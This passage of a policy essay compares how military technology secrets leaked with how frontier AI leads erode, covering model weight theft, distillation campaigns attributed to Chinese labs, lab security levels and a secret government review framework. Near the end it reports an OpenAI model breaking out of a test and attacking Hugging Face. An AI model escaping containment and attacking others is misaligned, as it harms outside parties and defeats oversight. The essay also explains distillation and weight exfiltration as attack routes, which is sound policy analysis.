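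An owner can avoid such exposure by hiding a weapon, but Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a completely hidden weapon is likely to underperform if its crews never practise with it in realistic conditions. Sensors and codebreaking machines largely avoid this problem because their operators practise every day on real targets. This difference probably explains more about how long secrets last than any other feature considered here.

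### Few people in the know

Simple arithmetic favours small groups. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of betraying it in any year. The chance that it survives t years among n people is then

0.999^(n × t)

According to Gilli and Gilli, the F-117's original design team had about 50 people, and about 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. A secret shared by 50 people has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting ten years, while one shared by 6,000 has about a 0.25 per cent chance of lasting even one year.

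The calculation assumes that any one of those people could give away the whole secret. That was true of William Weisband, who only had to tell Moscow which ciphers the Americans were reading, but it isn't true of an F-35 engineer, who knows only a small part of the aircraft. Limiting how many people know a secret therefore matters most when it fits into a sentence or a short paper, and even then it can leak. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, was one of very few people who could describe the whole bomb.

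Restricting access also has a drawback for the owner. Green and Long (2017) report in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that many players in classified American war games have no clearance for the most secret weapons. The organisers ask them to trust that the weapons will work, and one called such weapons "magic pixie dust".

### A rival that isn't looking

Several followers had the information and ignored it. Soviet aircraft designers took no interest in Ufimtsev's theory, and the Soviet navy tolerated noisy submarines for years. The German navy knew by 1903 that others were considering a battleship armed only with big guns, but its yards kept producing obsolete designs until late 1905.

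Secrecy can prolong this kind of neglect by hiding how much the leader has gained, as it did with submarine tracking.

Some of the longest leads lasted because a rival neglected the technology, but this was mostly luck. The leader can't control when a rival will start to take the technology seriously, and the change can be very fast. Stalin's bomb project went from a modest laboratory to a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and Germany caught up with the *Dreadnought* soon after it started trying.

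### A leader that keeps improving

IBM was delivering System/370 before the first Soviet copy of System/360 reached a customer, so improvement kept it ahead even though its manuals were on sale. Improvement also makes a leak less harmful, because the stolen design is out of date by the time the follower has built it.

A country can keep its lead by improving its technology only if there are useful improvements left to make. A slightly better hydrogen bomb adds little for a country that already has a reliable one, and a better codebreaking machine may not help against a target that has changed its ciphers. New designs must also reach service in time. Rolls-Royce's better engines came too late for the pilots who first faced the MiG-15 over Korea.

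A leader that stops producing weapons soon loses some of its advantage. Andrea Gilli told Gady that experience in making weapons fades quickly when nobody uses it, which fits the cost of restarting F-22 production. The United States limited this loss of experience by continuing to build the F-35.

### No market for the product

Customers want manuals, repairs and proof that a product works, all of which spread information. Commercial interest also draws in outside researchers. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years when hardly anyone outside government studied cryptography. Many more people worked on the subject in public in the 1990s, and two French researchers took only three years to find the flaw that the NSA had corrected in SHA.

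Stealth coatings and Fogbank had no civilian buyers, so a rival had no competing suppliers to approach. But the atomic bomb had no market either, and the American monopoly on it lasted only four years. Computers had the largest market of all the technologies in the table, and the American lead in them lasted for decades. Having no market helps to keep a secret, but it also leaves the leader without customers to pay for the next improvement.

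Crypto AG is the odd case, since its owners needed customers in order to have messages to read.

### When it pays to reveal

States sometimes gain more by showing a capability than by hiding it. A secret weapon can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it, and an enemy may not believe a claim that comes without proof. Political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long suggest that before revealing a capability, officials ask whether the state would have another way to do the same job if it lost this one, and how quickly the rival could respond.

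*Conceal or Reveal?*, their longer 2020 article, applies this to peacetime rivalries that last for decades. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when the rival may struggle to counter it.

In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released recordings of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The release won a political victory and did fairly little harm to American intelligence collection, because the United States had other sources of the same kind and Soviet air-defence commanders were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

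Green and Long's opposite example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could apparently have repaired the weaknesses it targeted easily, so the United States had a strong reason to keep the programme secret. But the evidence for the programme comes from East German intelligence, so the secret evidently leaked, and the Soviets may have repaired some of the weaknesses in the mid-1980s.

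A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Harold Brown tried to do with stealth in 1980. Holmes recommends this approach, and Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, cites the F-117 and B-2 as examples of disclosure that brought strategic benefits.

According to Green and Long, the United States also fed the Soviets false details about stealth, using what the Farewell documents had revealed about Soviet requests. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft. Such a system would have been hard to build even with accurate information, so its apparent absence doesn't prove the deception worked.

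Disclosure may also encourage countries other than the intended audience to build the same technology, as Britain's and China's atomic tests did. Allison, Herzog and colleagues debated this risk in *Correspondence* (2020).

### The secrets nobody knows about

The table is a biased sample because it includes only cases that historians know about. If the NSA had discovered a method in 1980 and still used it in secret, that lead would be among the longest, but nobody outside the agency could add it to the table. The conference paper *All the Ships that Never Sank* argues that severe selection bias of this general kind undermines the study of military innovation.

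Suppose a government created 100 secrets in 2000, half of which will last five years and half fifty. A historian writing in 2026 can find only the 50 that have already come out, and will conclude that secrets last five years, when the true average is 27.5 years.

Dramatic failures of secrecy are also easier to find than successes. Spy trials and congressional inquiries leave extensive records, while a secret that nobody stole may leave only one folder in a closed archive. Both effects make secrecy look less effective than it was.

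Other omissions make secrecy look more successful than it was. Agencies prefer to release stories that reflect well on them, as GCHQ did when it announced that it had invented public-key cryptography first. An undetected spy also leaves a secret looking safe, and the Americans believed for years that their naval codes were secure while Walker was selling the keys. In 1970 the Defense Science Board judged that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. Its members could consider secrets that no historian has seen, but they couldn't know which secrets Moscow already had.

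For these reasons, the table is not a sound basis for calculating how long a typical secret lasts. It is more reliable about causes, because the reason a Soviet factory struggled with a turbine blade doesn't depend on how many other secrets remain hidden. The oldest cases are probably the most representative, because governments have opened many of their files from the 1940s. The wartime patent orders show that most secrets of that decade ended when the government released them after the war, rather than through theft or rediscovery.

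## How a frontier AI lead leaks, compared with the military cases

The companies with the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead their rivals in finished models, the methods and data behind them, the computers to train and run them, and experienced staff. A rival could use a stolen model almost immediately, but one that lacked computers might need years to build or buy them. AI companies also sell access to their models, so a rival can learn a good deal from the product without breaking in.

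### Model weights

Training an AI model produces a huge file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has a working copy of the model. Soviet factories took almost three years to mass-produce the Nene jet engine because they had to learn to make every blade. Someone who steals a model's weights has nothing to manufacture, so they could be using the model within days or weeks.

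A frontier model is more like IBM's software than like the engine. The Soviet bloc could copy IBM's programs exactly, but its computers often had too little memory to run them. Someone who stole a frontier model would likewise need expensive chips to run it. A few servers might be enough for a small team of hackers or researchers, but offering the model to millions of people takes large data centres.

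The weights also don't show how the company produced them, much as a finished turbine blade didn't show how Rolls-Royce had treated the alloy. A thief could use the model and train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards, but could not work out from the file alone how to build its successor. This matters because models quickly become outdated. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, because it thought a general release too dangerous. By August it had Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

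A leaked model becomes outdated, but this gives its owner only limited protection. Like the Nene, a model that its maker has surpassed can still be valuable to a rival, and a model used to attack computer networks could do damage within weeks. The most valuable model to steal may also be one that no customer has used.

### Training methods

A training method is more like differential cryptanalysis, because a good researcher can grasp it from a short paper or a conversation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o1 improved with more training and more time to reason. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek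 released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method.

The central step is simple. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check. Each attempt gets a score, which the training program compares with the others:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose one attempt in four is right and scores 1, while the other three score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one has about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make reasoning like the right attempt more likely and reasoning like the wrong ones less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model tends to reason for longer and check its own work.

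DeepSeek had published this way of scoring in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so its researchers were already close. Independent rediscovery is therefore a good explanation for much of R1. OpenAI, however, accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. It did so in a February 2026 memo to a committee of Congress, according to Mahmood, who testified to the same committee. Copying o1's answers may have helped DeepSeek, but it can't be how DeepSeek got the scoring method, which it had published before o1 existed publicly.

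OpenAI's real lead was longer than four months, because it had the method before it released the model. The release then shortened the remaining lead by proving that the approach worked, as Hiroshima had done for the bomb. Anthropic recognises that it affects its rivals in this way. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, lists several ways Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere, including the spread of its internal research and the investment that follows when it shows what is possible and profitable.

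The comparison with codebreaking fails because far more people study AI. Few outsiders studied ciphers in 1974, but thousands of researchers in companies and universities now work on training methods. Some of them reproduced R1's main effect in small models within weeks of its publication.

### Staff, data and chips

People who know the methods can also take them to a rival. Noshir Gowadia took his knowledge of the B-2 to China, and in 2024 American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). But most of this movement is legal. An AI researcher can resign from one company and join its competitor, whereas a designer at Los Alamos could hardly take a job at the Soviet weapons laboratory. Some of what these researchers know is tacit, such as how to keep a training run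 going across thousands of chips when something fails. The need for tacit knowledge hinders China less than it hindered Iraq's bomb programme, because China already has teams with that experience.

Training data is partly like the results of nuclear tests, which were expensive to produce and easy to copy, but much of the text used in training is public. A strong model can also produce new data by writing practice problems, solving them and marking the answers, so anyone who can use the model can obtain some of its maker's advantage.

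Chips depend least on secrecy. Soviet computer designers had IBM's manuals but not good enough chips, and an AI company that knew every detail of a rival's training would still need a great many advanced chips to repeat it. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Only a few firms can make these chips, and others could not make them from stolen drawings alone, for the reasons Gilli and Gilli gave for jet engines.

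But the Soviet comparison exaggerates China's difficulty. China's chip industry is far stronger than the Soviet Union's was, and its companies can rent computing power abroad. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, so leaked methods partly make up for a shortage of chips.

### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects its answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. The student gains some of the teacher's skill without its developer needing access to the teacher's weights, data or training methods. Toner (2026) stressed in testimony to the US Senate that the technique is not inherently nefarious. Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and academics routinely use distillation in research.

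Distillation without permission has no good military parallel, because no weapons maker has to let a rival use its newest weapon millions of times. The nearest case is again Ryad, which gave the same results as IBM's computers with different circuits. But Soviet programmers achieved this by hand over several years, while training a student model is largely automatic. Britain could stop selling the Nene after 55 engines, whereas an AI company has to keep selling access to pay for its next model, and rivals can learn something from every answer even if the company keeps its weights and methods secret.

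A student model learns most from answers that include the teacher model's reasoning. Anthropic now gives customers shortened versions of some of this reasoning, and it tested the protection by training models on its own transcripts. Shortening the reasoning clearly reduced what the student models gained in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company described the protection as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass it.

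### The accusations of 2026

On 23 April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Later that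 month, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and published its own counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
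|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them directly is misleading. DeepSeek's total works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average. Anthropic also said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had collected such conversations through a company it secretly owned. Refusing service to a Chinese laboratory will not stop it from buying transcripts.

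These figures are hard to reconcile with the agencies' account. If exchanges averaged even 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's alone would total about 150 billion tokens. The agencies may have used older or narrower data, or chosen cautious wording. Five companies appear on both lists, but this is weak confirmation because the agencies probably relied partly on evidence from the AI companies.

Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and it has asked Congress to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese laboratories, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. But Anthropic can see which accounts use its service and what they ask for, so its counts deserve more trust than its claims about who is behind the accounts, though outsiders can't fully check either. The American government has been slow to act on the accusations. Lawfare notes that the government reportedly planned in June to put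 more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but did not do so.

### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models learned. Google has described one campaign against Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in programming, hacking or biology. Alibaba collected about 15,000 times that minimum number of transcripts.

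American officials think distillation explains a great deal. In the September advisory, they described it as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic supports this with its own research, in which student models improved substantially after training on fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The company also found that a student could gain dangerous biological or hacking skills from transcripts that hardly mentioned those subjects, because its general reasoning had improved.

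The White House was more guarded in April. Its memo, according to Axios, said that distilled models appeared to match American ones but warned that the resemblance might not hold up. A distilled model can do well on well-known tests and still fail on unfamiliar work, just as a Ryad, a Soviet-bloc computer, could run some IBM programs but not others. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, said the belief in large-scale copying was shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

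The best evidence of how a frontier AI lead leaks comes from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities to be in the same class as those of Mythos. GLM-5.3 was available by mid-August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil either of its Mythos models, which were not on general sale. Zhipu had tried to learn hacking from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, but gave up and turned to another American company's leading model.

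Zhipu may have learned a lot from that other model, so the case doesn't prove that it could have caught up alone, but it does show that keeping Mythos away from distillers did not keep its hacking ability exclusive for long. This may be partly because the ability was never as rare as it seemed. Fortune (2026) reported that in April some researchers already thought smaller, freely available models could do much of what Mythos did. But they based this on work with flaws that Anthropic had already announced, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

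Distillation seems to save Chinese companies time and money without fully explaining their progress. DeepSeek had its scoring method before o1, and a laboratory that only imitated others would stay behind the companies it copied, as the Soviet bloc stayed behind IBM. Chinese companies also used Claude as a research assistant. Alibaba used it to help build training systems and study new model designs, which could speed up original work as well as copying.

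### How well the companies guard their weights

RAND, an American research institute, devised the scale that most people use to judge how well an AI company protects its weights. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
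| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and disloyal staff |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

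Anthropic's statements largely support the finding. In August it said that its protections covered cybercriminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. The exception for insiders is serious because Klaus Fuchs, William Weisband and John Walker, who betrayed Cold War secrets, all had legitimate access to them.

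Outsiders have already gained access to some of the companies' secrets but not, as far as is publicly known, to the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned about its technology. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms had unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic said they had not reached the weights, and it ended their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

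The size of model weights gives them some natural protection. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights. If a model filled one terabyte and the network let out at most 100 kilobytes a second (both figures are invented), copying the model would take about 116 days, by which time the company might have a better one. This limit doesn't protect a training method or a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, because either might fit on a few pages.

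The companies are also trying to guard against spies on their staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). An FBI veteran runs its corporate security, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for a team that watches for risks among its employees, and it has warned investors about job applicants with false identities. Meta practises something close to compartmentation. Its most advanced AI laboratory has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

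These measures should help against an insider like Weisband, but they will not bring a company to level 5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching that level could take five years of research and very large investment. Rosen said better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, which could slow development. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built trial versions and planned to run some models in isolation soon. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

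### What secrecy could gain

In the bookkeeping model, the absorption time for model weights is close to zero, so secrecy can account for the whole of a lead, as it did in codebreaking. By this measure, guarding weights is worth far more than guarding the drawings of a stealth aircraft. But the time gained through secrecy can never exceed I, the time a rival needs without the leak, and in AI that time seems to be short.

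A rival can also try several routes at once, so the lead lasts only as long as the quickest one takes. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to match a new model on its own. Distillation would take six months, one waiting for the model to go on sale and five doing the work. If a spy could steal the weights after two months, the lead would last two months.

| Routes open to the rival | Rival catches up after |
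|---|---|
| Theft and distillation | 2 months |
| Theft only | 2 months |
| Distillation only | 6 months |
| Neither | 12 months |

In this example, preventing distillation does not extend the lead while the weights are easy to steal. Preventing theft alone extends it by four months, and preventing both extends it by ten. The example uses invented numbers and the generous assumption that a distilled model is as good as the original, but the pattern holds whenever theft is the quicker route. Defences against distillation may also make theft more likely. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it closes other ways of extracting its models' abilities.

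The case of Mythos and GLM-5.3 suggests that a rival can match some abilities within a few months without stealing them. Counting from the April announcement understates Anthropic's lead, because the company already had Mythos by then, and the comparison covers only hacking. The announcement may also have helped Zhipu by showing what a model could do. Even perfect security for the Mythos weights probably could not have kept this ability exclusive for years, since Zhipu matched it without any known theft.

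A lead of a few months can still be valuable if the leader has a plan for using it. Anthropic gave Mythos first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. An AI company is better placed than Rolls-Royce was, because it can decide in advance how defenders should use the time before a rival catches up.

A lead of a few months could also become more valuable if AI takes over more of the work of AI research. Anthropic thinks it plausible that by early 2027 its models could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. A company that kept such a model to itself might make several years' worth of progress before a rival matched that model, and its lead would then grow with each new one. However, a thief who stole the model's weights would gain the same advantage, because the model could help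 design its successor, which neither the Nene engine nor the atomic bomb could do.

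## What secrecy would cost AI developers and the public

Some writers think AI companies should guard their work as closely as weapons laboratories do, because a thief could use a stolen model to build its successor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that the American lead matters, that leaks are eroding it, that good security can preserve it, and that the benefits of that security outweigh its drawbacks. The drawbacks are the hardest part to judge, because they depend on what the companies hide and on how fast their rivals would advance without leaks.

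### Whether the lead matters and is leaking

Aschenbrenner expects AI that can automate AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and then to a decisive military advantage. He thinks a lead of one or two years would give the United States some time to make such systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to rush.

But nothing obliges whoever holds a lead to use it for safety. A hidden lead can also frighten a rival into moving faster, as Soviet missile secrecy did to Washington after 1957. Aschenbrenner replies that a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous kind because neither side can risk slowing down. That is plausible, but if Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest, the US lead is already little more than the margin he considered too small.

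He blamed poor security for the leaks. He wrote that in 2024 thousands of people had access to the companies' most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some of them talked about them at parties. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a later report describing how hackers could work out a small model's design from the power its hardware used. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that an American government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

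Aschenbrenner predicted that key American breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and that without those breakthroughs Chinese companies would be stuck once they ran out of text to train on. Chinese companies had good reasoning models by early 2025, but DeepSeek's own earlier research explains at least part of this. The lack of evidence of spying is no reason to assume spies were responsible, even though successful spies may leave no trace.

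His own figures also suggest that stolen methods are worth less when the lead is short. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. A company whose methods are t years ahead therefore has an advantage in computing power of

10^(0.5 × t)

A two-year lead is worth ten times the computing power. A 90-day lead is worth about 1.3 times, so a rival could cancel it with a third more chips. (Aschenbrenner expected some further gains that this formula leaves out.)

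### Whether security can hold it

Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. To stop a determined state from stealing secrets, he wants isolated data centres guarded like military bases, secure rooms for researchers, strict vetting and limits on staff leaving. He thinks companies could manage this only with government help.

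Arnold has written a book about the harms of excessive government secrecy, yet he proposes that the government treat the riskiest AI models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need security clearances. Low-risk models would stay unregulated.

The trading firms are a poor comparison for AI developers. They don't sell their rivals access to the product, and many stop departing staff from joining a competitor through contracts that California law mostly forbids. Vetting also failed to stop Klaus Fuchs and John Walker from spying. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that security only has to stay ahead of the effort China is making at the time, so it doesn't have to be perfect. That is a good reason to improve it early, but a rival's effort can grow very quickly, as Stalin's did after Hiroshima.

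### Whether the price is acceptable

Aschenbrenner admits that strict security would slow research, but he argues that a country is better off working at 90 per cent of its former speed and keeping its lead than letting a rival steal everything at once. A single company might still refuse such measures because it would lose ground to American competitors that didn't adopt them.

The comparison assumes that theft is instant and that the rival would be much slower without it. Suppose instead that the leader is three months ahead and the rival copies everything after a three-month delay. Without better security, the lead stays at three months. The table shows the lead after two years, in months of work at the leader's original speed, if security stops every leak. All the numbers are invented.

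| Rival's speed without leaks, compared with the leader's original speed | Security slows the leader by 10% | Security slows the leader by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |
| 80% | 5.4 months | 1.8 months |
| 100% | 0.6 months | 3 months behind |

Security lengthens the lead only if the leader, after slowing down, is still faster than the rival would be working alone. Aschenbrenner believed that American research was far ahead. If he was right, a 10 per cent slowdown would do little harm. DeepSeek's record suggests that the best Chinese companies are faster than he assumed, though nobody can measure how fast they would be without American help, because they have had so much of it.

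### What a company can hide

Locking up a model's weights costs much less than hiding research, and the two are easy to confuse because both count as "security".

| What the company hides | What outsiders can still do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use and test the model, read about its methods | Direct study of its internal workings |
| Methods | Use and test the model | Ideas to build on, and a way to check how training affects safety |
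| Test results | Run their own tests if they have access | Warning of what the developer already knows |
| The model's existence | Nothing | Any chance to test it or prepare for it |

A company can restrict access to its weights and still let its researchers publish papers. Isolated networks cost more, but they don't prevent a researcher from describing a model's dangerous behaviour to colleagues elsewhere.

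Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to protect both weights and methods, and in 2024 he considered methods more urgent. But keeping methods secret burdens developers and the public more than keeping weights secret does. It is also less likely to work, because a rival can find a method independently but can't rediscover a particular set of weights.

Companies often announce a strong model without releasing it. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI said an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic disclosed its unreleased Model 2 a year later. Investors and recruits like such announcements, so companies have some reason not to keep their best models completely secret.

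AI Frontiers expects that reason to weaken as models get better at AI research. A company may then prefer to use its best model itself rather than sell competitors the same help. By August 2025, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and its engineers had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's private data.

### Which of the old costs would return

Compartmentation would probably slow AI companies much as it slowed the builders of the A-12. A training run can fail because of the data, the software or the chips, and an engineer who can see only one of these may take much longer to find the fault. AI Frontiers also predicts that strict isolation would put off recruits who are used to Silicon Valley's openness. Losing skills, as happened with Fogbank, is less likely because several companies train large models all the time.

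Requiring clearances could exclude many of the researchers American companies now employ, because the government normally gives clearances only to citizens. The NSA's proposed rules for cryptography would force companies to seek exemptions for foreign staff or keep them out of important work, according to Geo News. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them. Enrico Fermi, Edward Teller and Rudolf Peierls, who all worked on the American bomb, were born abroad. So was the spy Fuchs, but two of the most damaging spies, Walker and Ted Hall, were American by birth, and a nationality test would not have excluded them.

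Secrecy would leave researchers outside the big companies with less published work to build on. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances, so outside researchers have already lost access to some of this work. Gross's study of wartime patents suggests that further restrictions would hurt small firms most. Outside researchers could still read what DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish, but American universities and start-ups would then depend increasingly on Chinese research.

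Withholding a model also costs its maker sales. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and the company withdrew the model altogether. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the shutdown of Anthropic's leading models lasted 19 days, and customers who had built products on them had no warning. Even a routine 30-day delay would use up a third of a 90-day lead over Chinese competitors. The loss would often be smaller, though, because the government could run its tests during the months companies already spend testing new models.

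Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the NSA's request to pause work on cryptography, according to one of Reuters' sources. Researchers at the companies were frustrated, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about codebreaking. The security expert Christopher Soghoian disagreed, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

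### Weaker checks on safety

Secrecy could leave the makers of unreleased AI models to judge their own work, much as it did on the A-12. The makers know the most about the models, but they also have the most to gain from believing the models are safe.

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, notes that two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, were then assigned to investigate. If the government classified such work, outside investigators would need clearances, and other researchers could not check their conclusions. Leicht also expects secrecy to reinforce itself, because once intelligence agencies hold the important information, they can argue that nobody else is qualified to make decisions.

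The public has already lost some official information. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models, but in June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo reported in *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* that CAISI's internal testing was expected to continue. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the change in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

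The halt was only partial, since NIST, CAISI's parent agency, later published pages about its work on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The government may be more willing to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models than those of American ones, though in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI was refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

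Companies know even more about how much AI is speeding up their own research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that much of the best evidence stays inside the companies, so a sudden acceleration could catch the government and the public unprepared. Companies could publish this kind of evidence, such as how much research their models do and what has gone wrong, without revealing their training methods.

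### The unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the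 preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what remained unclear, including which models it covered.

Trump's AI framework doesn't apply to open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Developers who release their weights therefore lose less from being left out of it than the big companies would. But the exemption also means the framework does little about strong Chinese models, which anyone can download.

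Lawyers have questioned whether the scheme is voluntary. The order rules out a mandatory licence, and a Just Security analysis argued that the administration could not lawfully impose one without authority from Congress. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release the model widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that companies can no longer safely refuse. The think tank often criticises Trump, but its conclusion fits how OpenAI behaved.

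The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign agency could learn which abilities the tests miss. De Mooy accepts this but argues that the government could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the time limit, the rules for early access and a way to appeal. American export rules worked this way for decades, stating publicly how long an encryption key could be before a product needed a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

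The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money, so their assessors could disagree with the director while preserving secrecy.

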